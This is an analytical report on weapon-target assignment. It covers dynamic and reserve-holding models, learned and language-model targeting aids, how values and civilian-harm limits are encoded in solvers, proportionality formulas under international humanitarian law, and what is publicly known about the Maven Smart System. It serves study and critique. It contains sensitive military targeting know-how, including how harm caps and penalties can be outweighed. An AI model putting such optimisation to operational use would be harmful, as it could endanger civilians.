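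Checking which targets survived takes time, which a defender under missile attack may not have. When only a few rounds are possible, the best policy is to fire several weapons in each, but fewer in the early rounds to avoid wasting them on targets that are already destroyed. In the last round, the defender fires all remaining weapons, which is right only if no further attack is coming.

### Holding a weapon for a target that has not appeared

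Kline distinguishes shoot-look-shoot from the two-stage problem, in which the force keeps a reserve for a second wave of targets that it can describe only by probabilities. In the pure form of this problem, the force never gets another shot at survivors of the first wave, so the whole reserve is for the second wave.

Suppose a force has two weapons, each with a kill probability of 0.5. A target worth 6 is present now and will soon be out of reach. Another, worth 10, will appear later with probability 0.5.

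| Plan | Expected from the present target | Expected from the later target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire both now | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Fire one, hold one | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Hold both | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Holding one weapon is best. If the later target appears with probability q instead of 0.5, this plan is worth 3 + 5q, which exceeds the 4.5 from firing both weapons now whenever q is above 0.3. Holding both is never best, even if the later target is certain to come. Raising the forecast from 0.25 to 0.35 therefore reduces the weapons fired at the present target from two to one and raises its chance of survival from one in four to one in two, even though the target itself has not changed.

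Holding a weapon back is worthwhile only if the forecast multiplied by the later target's value exceeds 3, so raising that value from 10 to 12 lowers the forecast needed from 0.3 to 0.25. Some models in Kline's survey also include a penalty for waiting or a discount on value destroyed later. In the example, multiplying later value by anything below 0.6 would send both weapons at the present target.

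A person reviewing the recommendation would see one weapon paired with one target, but not the forecast, the later target's value or the discount, all of which shaped the pairing. Static assignment can't produce this kind of hidden planning, in which the competing target doesn't exist yet and so can't appear on any list of targets left out.

### Comparing a shot now with a shot later

If the force can see the first result before the present target gets away, it can do better than any plan in the table. It fires one weapon at the present target. If that weapon hits, the force keeps the other for the later target, where it is worth 2.5. If it misses, the force fires again at the present target, where a second shot is worth 3. The expected total is 5.75.

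The comparison of 3 with 2.5 is an example of a threshold policy, under which the software fires a weapon only if the immediate expected gain is at least what the weapon would be worth later. *A Sequential Partial Information Bomber-Defender Shooting Problem* (Kalyanam, Casbeer and Pachter, 2020) proves that such a policy is optimal for a bomber that carries identical weapons past a fixed sequence of targets, where any target that survives an attack shoots back. The threshold is lower when the bomber has more weapons left, and it never falls when more targets lie ahead. A short backward calculation gives all the thresholds without solving the full recursion.

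Such regularities can seem plausible but be hard to prove. In a related problem, a bomber fires volleys at enemy fighters, and researchers long assumed that having more weapons left should never lead it to fire a smaller volley. According to Kalyanam and colleagues, the question stayed open for 43 years before someone found counterexamples.

Index policies also simplify the problem, by avoiding the need to examine every combination of survivors. Glazebrook, Kirkbride and colleagues, in *Index policies for shooting problems*, treat targets as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who must choose which of several slot machines to play next. The software calculates a number for each target from that target's own condition, and the shooter fires at the target with the highest number. This approach can suit a shooter who doesn't know how many shots remain better than one with a fixed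 stock. Glazebrook and Washburn note that the problem may have an index solution when the chance of running out is the same after each shot.

### Estimating what a reserve is worth

When exact calculation is infeasible, approximate dynamic programming replaces the true value of future states with an estimate. Kline's version adds an imaginary target that stands for everything that might appear in the second wave. The program divides weapons between this target and the present ones, holding in reserve those assigned to the imaginary target. It then draws a random second wave and calculates how one more or one fewer reserved weapon of each type would have changed the result. It uses this to adjust the imaginary target's value, then repeats the process, giving each new draw less weight than the one before.

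Kline compared this method with the exact optimum and with a simple rule that fires one weapon at each present target and saves the rest. Over 11 small settings, with 30 random problems in each, the method averaged 92.7 percent of the optimum and the simple rule about 88 percent. The rule did better in one setting, with 99.7 percent against the method's 95.8. In 33 larger settings, where no exact answer was available, the method did significantly better than the rule in 28, by 0.05 to 18.5 percent, and took less than two minutes.

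The gain is modest for such a complex method, and it depends on a good forecast. The second waves in the tests followed the same kind of distribution that the method had sampled to estimate the value of a reserve, so the results measure how well it plans when the forecast is right.

Another of Kline's models includes both a second wave to prepare for and a chance to fire again at survivors. It recalculates the remaining assignments and the firing order after every engagement, so the plan a person saw at the start may change after the first one.

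### Simple rules with feedback after each round

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, ask how much of the benefit of full dynamic planning a simple rule can capture. Their defender faces a known set of incoming threats and has the same number of shots in every round. After each round, the defender learns which threats survived. The state is the set of survivors, and the decision is how to divide the round's shots among them. The defender must use every shot in every round, so it cannot hold any in reserve. The model assigns no values to targets, and the threats differ only in how hard they are to stop.

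Chen and colleagues consider three goals: clearing all threats as quickly as possible, maximizing the chance of clearing them by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible on threats that an earlier shot in the same round has already stopped. They test a "fair" rule, which spreads shots evenly regardless of difficulty, and two greedy rules, which treat each round as the last. One greedy rule maximizes the chance of clearing everything in that round, and the other minimizes waste.

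For two to seven threats, they calculated the exact optimum and used it as the main baseline. The greedy rule suited to each goal came within about 1 percent of the optimum, averaged over many combinations of difficulty. The fair rule's average gap never exceeded 15 percent, and it is exactly optimal when all threats are equally hard or when there are only two shots a round. Random allocation did worst. For 10 to 30 threats, the optimum took too much computation, so they could only compare the rules with one another in simulation. In those simulations, a more computationally demanding method that solves a linear program every round was slightly better than the greedy rule at avoiding waste, but only when shots were scarcest.

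These averages are reassuring, but some individual cases are bad. The greedy rule for avoiding waste always achieves at least 63 percent of the optimum. The greedy rule for meeting a deadline has no such minimum, and Chen and colleagues construct a series of problems in which its chance of success shrinks towards zero as a share of the best possible chance.

Two of their examples show that an optimal first round can look odd. In the first, three threats survive a single shot with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the defender has three shots in each of three rounds. To have the best chance of meeting the deadline, the defender should fire two shots at the hardest threat, one at the next, and none at the easiest, which can wait because a single shot would probably stop it. In the second example, there are four threats, with survival probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the defender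 has three shots in each of two rounds. Here it should ignore the hardest threat in the first round and fire once at each of the others.

In both cases, the plan leaves a threat alone because of the later rounds. Someone who reviews only the first round can't tell whether the plan assigns fire to that threat later or never.

### Policies learned in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent plays through many simulated engagements and adjusts its choices to raise its score, so nobody needs to write down the recursion. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) trained an agent to defend three zones against 50 drones with four weapons. The agent repeatedly chooses which drone each weapon should aim at, using imperfect readings of the drones' positions and explosive power. Whenever a drone hits a zone,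 the agent loses points equal to the drone's explosive power times the zone's value.

Over 500 simulated attacks, the agent let through 40.7 percent of the possible damage on average, compared with 52.1 percent for a hand-written rule. That rule scores each drone by its explosive power and its distance from the zones, weighted by the zones' value and size, but ignores its speed, even though some drones can fly three times as fast as others. Palmas compared the agent only with this rule and with choosing drones at random, not with an optimizer that recalculates as the attack unfolds. The result shows that learning beats a fairly crude rule, but not whether it beats the methods described above.

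Palmas presents the agent as decision support that would give human operators a ranked list of targets to approve or modify. No operators took part in the experiment. The simulated area is 200 metres across and the fastest drones fly at 30 metres a second, so an operator would have only seconds to consider each change.

Choosing targets for four weapons is a narrow task, and learning becomes much harder as the task widens. *AGAMOTTO* (2026) describes an attempt to generate whole courses of action, or proposed ways to carry out a military task. It found that software can simulate tactical outcomes in or near real time, but that pure reinforcement learning takes too long to be practical. Combining reinforcement learning with imitation learning, in which a program learns from example decisions, showed promise.

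### Asking a language model

*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, by two researchers at the German Aerospace Center, uses a language model for the reassignment. At each update, a program sends the model the distances, closing speeds, threat levels, asset priorities, arrival time of each target, and previous assignment, and prompts it to list one target for each interceptor. The program checks the format of the reply and prompts the model again if the format is invalid. After repeated failures, the program uses a conventional solver instead.

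The test was a single two-dimensional scenario with ten interceptors, three protected assets and ten incoming targets that did not manoeuvre. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is far behind current models, and each query took one to two seconds. The interceptors stopped every target. The paper calls the performance of the Hungarian method, mixed-integer programming and an auction algorithm "similar or comparable" but gives no figures and leaves thorough benchmarking to future work.

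We can conclude little from this about the model's judgement. The method can use the Hungarian algorithm for the first assignment, and the prompt instructs the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. Since there were as many interceptors as targets and the targets flew straight, repeating a good first assignment would probably have been enough.

Weights for distance, speed and priority record how someone chose to trade one against another, and a reviewer can read them and object. In the language-model version, nobody has to set these weights, which the researchers count as an advantage, but the trade-off then happens inside the model. The researchers also call the approach interpretable because the model can explain its choices in words. In their own example of a possible reply, however, the explanation mentions reassigning two interceptors, while the list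 above it is identical to the previous assignment.

### Where the models are weak

Chen and colleagues assume that shots succeed or fail independently, as do Glazebrook and Washburn. This assumption matters more in a dynamic model than in a static one, because a miss can be evidence that something is wrong. If both shots in the reserve example rely on the same coordinates, and so hit or miss together, a second shot after a miss is worthless. Under the independence assumption, that shot is still worth 3, so firing it appears better than keeping a reserve worth 2.5. The state lists only survivors and remaining weapons, so it does not record that a target has already survived several shots.

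The basic models also assume that the force knows which targets are dead. In the reserve example, suppose that a sensor reports 80 percent of live targets as live but reports 10 percent of dead ones as live. After one shot and a "live" report, the probability that the target is alive is 0.89, and a second shot is worth 2.67, just enough to justify firing. If the sensor reports 20 percent of dead targets as live, that probability drops to 0.8 and the shot is worth only 2.4. The force should keep the weapon whatever the sensor reports, so looking has no value.

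Glazebrook and Washburn prove that when all weapons and targets are identical, the best policy is to fire at the target most likely to be alive. They knew of no efficient way to find the best policy when weapons or targets differ. Kalyanam and colleagues show by counterexample that their threshold rule is no longer optimal when surviving targets shoot back only sometimes, because a target that doesn't shoot back may still be alive.

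U.S. Air Force doctrine sometimes allows estimated damage assessments. These can't improve the next decision, because they only repeat the kill probability that the solver started with. If the software records such an estimate as a confirmed kill, it will also drop targets that survived.

Most of these opponents don't react. Palmas's drones follow routes fixed in advance, and the German Aerospace Center's targets fly straight. In one version of Kalyanam and colleagues' model, however, a target that survives an attack can hold its fire and play dead, and they work out when this benefits the target in a case with two targets. An opponent can also exploit the decision to hold weapons in reserve. In the example above, an opponent who can raise the forecast probability of a later target above 0.3, perhaps with a decoy, doubles the present target's chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent.

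## Who decides what a target is worth and what the plan may not do?

A solver takes target values, kill probabilities and limits as given. In Norkin's model, as in most of the literature, a target's value is a parameter, and the mathematics is the same wherever the number came from. In a real headquarters, staff and other software produce these inputs before any solver runs.

| Input | What it supplies | Where it can enter the model |
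|---|---|---|
| Commander's guidance | Objectives and priorities, in words | Target values, once someone converts it |
| High-payoff target list | Targets in order of how much their loss would help the commander's plan | Target values |
| Attack guidance | When and how to attack each kind of target, and to what effect | Allowed pairings, timing, a minimum chance of destruction |
| Weapon-effects estimate | Chance that a weapon achieves the effect | Kill probabilities |
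| No-strike list | Places and objects the force must not attack | Removal of targets before the solver runs |
| Collateral damage estimate | Expected civilian harm from a given weapon against a given target | A limit, a penalty or nothing |

Target values are judgements, so staff cannot use the results of a strike to show that a radar was worth 6 and not 5. They can at least compare the weapon-effects and collateral damage estimates, which are predictions, with what happens.

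A no-strike list works only if everyone has the current version. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staffs revising separate copies of the target list in spreadsheets and slides, so one headquarters may plan an attack on something that another has already moved to the no-strike list. A shared database would fix this problem, but not the kind of error behind the Minab strike, where the underlying intelligence was old. They also suggest that software could feed a commander's guidance and priorities directly into the systems that build the tasking order. Because guidance comes in words, a person or a program would still have to turn it into numbers.

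### What a ranking leaves out

The force in the earlier example has four identical weapons, each with a kill probability of 0.5, and faces targets A, B and C, worth 10, 6 and 4. The best plan sends two weapons to A and one each to B and C. But the commander may have said only that A comes before B and B before C. Many sets of values fit that order, and they lead to different plans.

| Values of A, B and C | Weapons on A | Weapons on B | Weapons on C |
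|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 2, 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10, 6, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10, 6, 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

These are all the ways to use four weapons without giving a lower-ranked target more than a higher-ranked one. Choosing among them depends on the numerical values assigned to the targets. Even the neutral-looking values of 3, 2 and 1 do not identify a single best plan, because a second weapon on B and a first on C would each gain 0.5.

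The conversion adds two claims that nobody stated. The first is that targets can be traded at a fixed rate. If A is worth 10, B is worth 6 and C is worth 4, a 40 percent chance of destroying A is as good as destroying C for certain. The second is that values add up, so destroying B and C together is exactly as good as destroying A. But if B and C are two bridges over the same river, destroying only one may gain almost nothing, and giving each bridge its own value cannot express that.

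Lowering C's value from 4 to 2 removes C from the plan and sends its weapon to B, though C ranks third at both values. The switch occurs at 3, where a first weapon on C and a second on B both gain 1.5. C's value could rise to 10 without changing the plan, so an analyst who enters 9 instead of 4 changes nothing, while one who enters 2.9 spares C. The analyst can't tell which kind of error matters by looking at C alone, because the switching point depends on the other targets and on the number of weapons available. With a fifth weapon, it moves from 3 to 2.5.

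A low kill probability can also remove a target from the plan. The gain from a first weapon is the target's value times the kill probability, so if C keeps its value of 4 but the estimated kill probability against it falls below 0.375, C drops out. The finished plan looks the same whether an engineer's estimate or an officer's judgement removed the target.

Software can calculate such switching points. *Uncertainty Intervals for Robust Bottleneck Assignment* (2020) does so for a related problem, where the aim is to make the worst pairing as good as possible instead of maximizing a total. Its algorithms find how much the weights can change before a different assignment becomes best. If that margin is too narrow, they can only alert the user, because they don't look for a more robust plan.

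In fast engagements, a formula may set the targets' values. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* gives each incoming target one term for its threat level and another for context, such as its distance from a defended asset or its predicted time to impact. The context term changes as the target flies. People then decide in advance how to calculate importance, but nobody ranks the individual targets.

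An objective without target values still involves a judgement about what targets are worth. Norkin also considers maximizing the probability of destroying all the targets, which needs no values but treats every target as equally indispensable. In the four-weapon example, the best plan under this objective sends one weapon to each of the three targets and the fourth to any of them. The probability of destroying all three is 0.1875 whichever target gets the fourth weapon. If the force had only two weapons, every plan would score zero, including holding fire, so the solver could not rank them.

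### Missiles destroyed or assets saved

People who agree on every number can still disagree about what to maximize. Mammadov and colleagues list earlier models that maximize the destruction of targets, the overall probability of damage, the safety of the defender's own assets or the cost efficiency of the weapons. The difference between destroying targets and protecting assets is easiest to see in missile defence.

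*Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I* (Hosein and Athans, 1990) distinguishes target-based objectives, which give a value to each incoming missile, from asset-based ones, which give a value to each thing the missiles might hit. Suppose two equally valuable assets face two missiles each, any missile that gets through destroys its asset, and the defender has two interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8.

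| Plan | Expected missiles destroyed | Expected assets saved |
|---|---|---|
| Both interceptors at one missile | 0.96 | 0 |
| One interceptor at a missile aimed at each asset | 1.6 | 0 |
| One interceptor at each missile aimed at the same asset | 1.6 | 0.64 |

If the defender counts missiles, every assignment to separate missiles scores 1.6, so the last two plans are equally good. If the defender counts assets, splitting the interceptors saves nothing, because one unengaged missile still reaches each asset. Sending both interceptors against the missiles aimed at one asset saves it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the best plan abandons the other asset. Four of the six ways to send the interceptors at separate missiles split the defence, so a target-based solver that broke ties at random would have a two-in-three chance of choosing a plan that saves neither asset.

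With Aₖ for the value of asset k, and rⱼ for the chance that missile j destroys its asset if it gets through, the asset-based objective is:

maximize Σₖ Aₖ × Πⱼ (1 − rⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ)

The product over j covers only the missiles aimed at asset k. It links those missiles because the asset survives only if all of them fail. When each missile is aimed at a different asset, the formula reduces to the target-based one.

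Target-based objectives produce what Hosein and Athans call a "subtractive" defence, and asset-based objectives produce a "preferential" one, in which the defender protects some assets and leaves others undefended. An attacker who aims several missiles at each asset is in effect trying to make a subtractive defence useless. But a preferential defence requires the defender to know where each missile is heading. Without that information, subtractive defence is the best available.

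The asset-based problem is also harder to solve. In the example, a first interceptor gains nothing wherever it goes, so the greedy rule has no basis for assigning it. Returns on additional interceptors increase before they diminish. Suppose ten missiles attack an asset, each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.8, and each surviving missile has a 0.9 chance of destroying the asset. With one interceptor per missile, the asset survives with probability 0.14. With two per missile, that probability rises to 0.69, about five times as high for twice as many interceptors.

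Hosein and Athans avoid the difficulty when these probabilities depend only on the asset under attack. They replace each asset's curve with the lowest curve that lies on or above it and does have diminishing returns, then apply the greedy rule, which gives a near-optimal result. Every defended asset, with at most one exception, gets the same number of interceptors against each missile aimed at it. The defended assets are those with high values, few attacking missiles or both.

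*A Suite of Weapon Assignment Algorithms for a SDI Mid-Course Battle Manager* (Metler, Preston and Hofmann, 1990) describes software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence programme of the 1980s. The software first chose which assets to defend, using methods that included a genetic algorithm, and then allocated weapons against the missiles aimed at those assets. The assets included population centres, command posts, airfields and launch sites for nuclear missiles, each with a value "assigned by the defense". Somebody therefore had to value cities and launch sites on the same scale before the software could choose which to defend.

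### Three ways to write a limit

The standard formula has no term for civilians, so an algorithm that optimizes it can reduce harm to them only by accident. Mammadov and colleagues write that advanced assignment algorithms "minimize collateral damage", but a solver accounts for civilian harm only if somebody writes it in as a hard constraint, a penalty or a second objective.

Suppose target A stands near homes and each weapon fired at it causes an expected civilian harm of 1, in some agreed unit. Targets B and C are isolated. These are the best plans for each level of harm up to 2. Higher levels only make the total worse.

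| Weapons on A, B and C | Expected value destroyed | Expected civilian harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 11.5 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 12.5 | 2 |

A solver that ignores harm picks the last plan. With a hard constraint that caps total harm at 1, it picks the middle one, and would do so even if A were worth a thousand. Hard constraints therefore suit absolute prohibitions such as a no-strike list. However, harm within the cap doesn't lower a plan's score. With a cap of 2, the solver accepts the second unit of harm to gain 1 in value, and would accept it to gain 0.01.

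Hard constraints can also conflict. If attack guidance requires a 90 percent chance of destroying A, the force must assign all four weapons to A, which causes a harm of 4 and breaks a harm cap of 1. An exact solver then finds no solution, and somebody has to decide which limit to relax.

Some faster methods can return a plan that violates a constraint. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* uses a common rule for comparing two plans. It adds up each plan's violations of all constraints, and the plan with the smaller total is preferred. The objectives count only when the totals are equal. The constraints in its weapon-assignment test concern radars and launchers. If a designer added a cap on civilian harm under the same rule, a breach of the cap would count like a breach of a launcher limit, and a search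 that ran out of time could return a plan that breached either. Other algorithms relax constraints early in the search and tighten them later. A limit in such software is reliable only if a separate check rejects any final plan that violates it.

A penalty subtracts a set amount from the objective for each unit of harm. In the example, a penalty below 1 per unit leaves two weapons on A, a penalty between 1 and 4 leaves one, and a penalty above 4 leaves none. Unlike a cap, a penalty discourages every unit of harm, including the first, but a high enough target value outweighs it. At a penalty of 2, the solver assigns one weapon to A. If an analyst then doubles A's value to 20, the solver assigns the second weapon again, which adds back the second unit of harm. A penalty of 2 also implies that destroying C, worth 4, justifies two units of civilian harm, a judgment few people would state explicitly.

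With two objectives, the solver looks for the Pareto frontier, the set of all plans that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on the other. Norkin builds one for target value and weapon cost by solving the problem repeatedly with different budgets, and the same procedure works for civilian harm. Here the frontier consists of the three plans in the table. Allowing the first unit of harm adds 4 to the target value, and allowing the second adds only 1. A person then has to choose one of the plans. If the software chooses by a preset rule, whoever wrote the rule has made the choice.

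None of the three encodings fits a limit that refers a decision to someone else. The US military has used a non-combatant casualty value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a more senior commander. A strike below that number could still be unlawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military decisions, changes the value's meaning by adopting it as a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. If a solver used the value as a cap, expected civilian deaths below it would not count against a plan.

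### Can a formula express proportionality?

The rule of proportionality in international humanitarian law, also known as the law of war, forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, write the rule as a test that a computer can run. An option is legal if

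expected civilian harm ÷ expected military advantage ≤ p

where p is the threshold at which harm becomes excessive. This is a hard constraint, but its limit rises with the advantage. Separate tests cover the duty to minimize harm and the duty to prefer the less harmful of two targets that offer a similar advantage. The program then ranks the options that pass by military advantage. Human annotators supply the numbers behind it. They score examples of outcomes for military advantage, civilian life and other values, and a program learns to score new outcomes from theirs.

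The law gives no number for p, so suppose it is 0.25, and measure military advantage by the expected value destroyed. In the four-weapon plan, the attack on A has an advantage of 7.5 and a harm of 2. The ratio of harm to advantage is 0.27, which exceeds p, so the attack fails the test. If an analyst raises A's value from 10 to 11, the ratio falls to 0.24 and the attack passes. Raising a target value that was entered to help allocate weapons therefore also raises the amount of harm the legal limit allows.

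The result also depends on what counts as one attack. For the plan as a whole, harm is 2 and advantage is 12.5, a ratio of 0.16, so the plan passes even at A's original value. It passes because the advantage from B and C, where no civilians are at risk, offsets the harm at A. Several states, including the United Kingdom, joined the treaty that codifies the rule with a declaration that the advantage is that of the attack as a whole, not of isolated parts. How much a single attack can include is still open to dispute, but applying the test to a day's total would stretch the definition very far.

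The formula for minimizing harm has a similar problem. It selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. If one option has a harm of 10 and an advantage of 40, and another has a harm of 20 and an advantage of 100, it selects the second, which doubles the harm. A commander might lawfully make the same choice if the first option gave up too much advantage, but that would be a judgement about the particular case, whereas using the formula settles the matter in advance for every case.

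Kwik and colleagues call their proposed system hypothetical, don't claim that anyone can build all its parts, and acknowledge that human commanders don't put numbers on harm or advantage. They argue for using numbers because an explicit test is easier to inspect than a neural network's overall output. They would let opaque learning methods estimate harm and advantage but keep the legal tests as readable rules. This would help an investigator find out which test an attack passed, but it would help less in judging whether the advantage deserved its score, because that number comes from the opaque part.

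Other lawyers support using a method but don't go as far as endorsing a formula. A 2018 paper from Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that a decision-maker must assign a value or weight to the expected harm before balancing it against the advantage. It calls "excessive" a "wide but not indeterminate standard" and urges armed forces to develop methods that help people assign those weights. A weight need not be a number, but a staff that never states a weight will find it hard to show that it balanced harm against advantage.

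Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, sees a benefit in modelling indirect harm. An electrical substation, for example, may power both a military site and a hospital. Without a model, the length of a blackout and its effects on water and health care stay vague, so the commander has wide latitude in judging what was foreseeable. A simulation can estimate how long the power will be out and which areas will lose it, which makes the harm foreseeable and means the commander has to weigh it.

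The same argument applies in reverse to whatever the data omit. Geairon mentions improvised repairs and informal aid routes, which databases seldom record. Other effects are hard to quantify. For example, a strike near a school may end lessons for a long time and close a building that people also use as a shelter. A commander could weigh everything the software shows in good faith and still miss serious harm.

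The more basic objection is that the comparison isn't a calculation. The Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, summarizes an article that calls the assessment "contextual, qualitative, and value-laden" and doubts that data-driven software can perform it. Even a recommendation could compromise the recipient's judgement. Some people who build such models share part of this concern. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022) presents a model that weighs harm against advantage, but also raises problems with explaining the model's results and with the legal standard of what a reasonable commander would decide.

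Numbers are easiest to justify for estimates of harm, which staff can check against events and improve, and hardest to justify for p. A fixed p implies that twice the advantage always justifies twice the harm, but the wording of the rule does not state this. A solver could reasonably use a low ratio as a screen that sends doubtful attacks to a lawyer. Treating every attack below the threshold as lawful, however, would replace legal judgement with the screen.

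### Why the standard model uses every weapon

The standard formula counts only the value of the targets that survive, with no penalty for firing. Firing any weapon that has some chance of destroying a target that might otherwise survive therefore improves the total, however slightly. The stock constraint allows the solver to leave weapons unused, but doing so never improves the total.

Suppose the force in the example has ten weapons instead of four. The best plan fires all ten, four at A and three each at B and C, for an expected 18.1 out of a possible 20. The tenth weapon adds only 0.5. With a hundred weapons, the solver would fire all hundred, except for weapons that can't affect any target and shots at targets that are already certain to be destroyed.

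One remedy is to subtract the cost of the weapons from the expected value destroyed, as Norkin does in one version of the objective. The solver then assigns another weapon only if it would add more to the expected value destroyed than it costs.

| Cost per weapon | Weapons fired, from a stock of ten | On A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4, 3, 3 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 4, 3, 2 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2.2 | 3 | 2, 1, 0 |

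At a cost of 2.2, the force leaves C alone and keeps seven weapons. The cost also makes the absolute size of the target values matter. Without it, only their ratios matter, so multiplying every value by ten doesn't change the plan. At a cost of 2.2, the same multiplication makes the force fire all ten weapons again. Somebody therefore has to decide how much destroying a target is worth relative to using a missile. The reserve value in dynamic models has a similar effect, because firing a weapon now gives up what it would be worth later.

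A minimum gain per shot can also serve as a stopping rule, and it has the same effect as a cost when the weapons are identical. A minimum value per target only removes targets from the list. If staff exclude every target worth less than 5, C is removed, but the solver still fires all ten weapons, five at A and five at B.

Caps on firing are common and have a similar weakness. Metler and colleagues limit total shots and the shots in each period. Unless another rule applies, the solver fires up to whatever limit someone sets. Shin and colleagues limit the number of weapons per target because a launcher needs time to prepare the next shot, and they find that this gives "more reasonable results". Without that limit, their launchers can fire until they are empty. A limit of two per target would stop the force in the example at six weapons, but adding targets to the list would raise that number.

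The most direct solution is to specify what result is enough. Hosein and Athans cite earlier work that fixes the level of defence and minimizes the number of interceptors needed to reach it. In the example, a commander who asks for an expected destroyed value of 12 needs four weapons and keeps six. The solver stops at four because the commander has defined success, which the standard model does not require.

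If the stock of ammunition is the only limit on a plan, resupply removes that limit. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending Maven to forecast ammunition needs from planned targets and keep a draft resupply order ready for a commander to approve. They have good reason to, since faster targeting uses up artillery units' ammunition sooner. But if the plans came from a solver that doesn't penalize using weapons, each delivery would lead to a larger plan, which would then lead to a larger order.

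## What is publicly known about how Maven matches weapons to targets?

Public knowledge of the Maven Smart System comes from a staged demonstration, interviews with officials, and a few analysts who have seen Palantir's unpublished documentation. Researchers, by contrast, publish the formulas behind their allocation models.

The demonstration was part of a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, at a Palantir conference on March 12, 2026. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a third-party web page, combines a transcript of the talk with captions that describe the screens. The recommender's name and several details about it appear only in the captions, so they depend on Flecto's reading of the screens.

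### From a click to a fire order

In the demonstration, computer vision draws a box around a vehicle in a video feed. The user opens a menu and nominates the vehicle to a target board, a step Stanley describes as "left click, right click, left click". On the board, each target is a card that moves through columns as staff deal with it. Flecto lists the columns as deliberate, dynamic, pending pairing, paired, in execution, pending battle damage assessment, and complete.

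Stanley calls the next step course of action generation, in which the software will "automatically identify what the best asset to prosecute a target looks like". An asset can be any unit, vehicle or aircraft that carries a weapon. According to the captions, the tool is called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender, and its top match was a Stryker armoured vehicle with a .50-calibre machine gun, 750 rounds and a time to target of 4 minutes 23 seconds. A person then selects one of the options. A "course of action" here can be as little as one vehicle against one target.

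Stanley says the user can go straight from that selection to the attack, but doesn't explain how the order is sent. For artillery, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that once a person approves, Maven sends the target information and the fire order to the artillery unit through the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which the Army and Marine Corps use to control artillery. That system also supplies Maven with information about the firing units.

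In the demonstration, a damage assessment panel on the same screen gave a figure above 95 percent for each of three findings: the target was destroyed, it no longer functioned, and there was no collateral damage. The captions don't make clear whether these figures measure the software's confidence, the extent of the damage or something else. They also don't show whether the figures came from observing the target or from the weapon's expected effect.

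The scenario was at least partly invented, since its opening satellite image shows Woody Island, a Chinese-held island in the South China Sea. The demonstration is good evidence that these screens exist and that a user can go from detection to order without leaving them. It is much weaker evidence of how staffs use them in a war, when there are hundreds of cards on the board. Stanley said the process once took hours and eight or nine separate systems, and the time has since fallen "significantly". Flecto makes the more specific claim that it now takes minutes.

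Secondhand accounts can make the talk sound more informative than it was. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites the talk as a source on how the US used Maven in Iran, and writes that the software generates courses of action covering attack vectors and munitions. In Flecto's transcript, Stanley mentions neither Iran nor attack vectors. Klare may have relied on the video or on other statements, but the transcript supports only the narrower claim that Maven identifies the best asset for a target.

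### What the recommender compares

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on the public demonstrations and some of Palantir's unpublished documentation. According to the paper, an algorithm suggests and ranks assets for a particular strike, and users can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel.

Flecto's captions give a longer list: "AGM Match", time to target, distance, fuel and munitions, each with a slider that sets its weight. The captions don't spell out AGM. It may stand for attack guidance matrix, the table that holds the commander's attack guidance, in which case this criterion would measure how well an asset fits that guidance. Another common meaning, air-to-ground missile, is less likely because it would make little sense for a machine gun on a Stryker.

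Maven's sliders suggest that it uses a weighted score, but neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published the formula. The following example uses invented scores out of 10 for two assets.

| | Time to target | Fuel | Munitions | Total with equal weights | Total with 60% on time, 20% on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset P | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Asset Q | 5 | 8 | 8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

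Q ranks first with equal weights, but P ranks first once time's weight exceeds about 47 percent. If Maven works this way, whoever sets the sliders influences every later recommendation until someone changes them. An officer who approves a strike by P might see that it is the top match without knowing that an earlier setting put it there. Flecto writes that commanders adjust the weights, but Stanley's transcript doesn't cover who sets them, what the defaults are, or whether the system logs changes.

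The captioned list doesn't include a kill probability, a target value or the number of shots to fire, all of which the standard assignment formula uses or calculates. "Munitions" or "AGM Match" may cover some of these. Taken at face value, though, the list resembles the way a dispatcher chooses an ambulance, by finding which suitable vehicle can get there soonest with enough fuel. That is useful, but someone else would still have to do the weaponeering.

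Maven also contains large language models, but neither CSIS nor Breaking Defense connects them to the ranking of assets. CSIS treats the recommendation algorithm and the language-model tools separately. It reports that Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson likewise describes software that can draft potential courses of action from libraries of intelligence reports. The adjustable weights used in the ranking suggest a more conventional program. But a staff could use both, with a language model for suggestions on what to attack and the recommender for suggestions on who should attack it.

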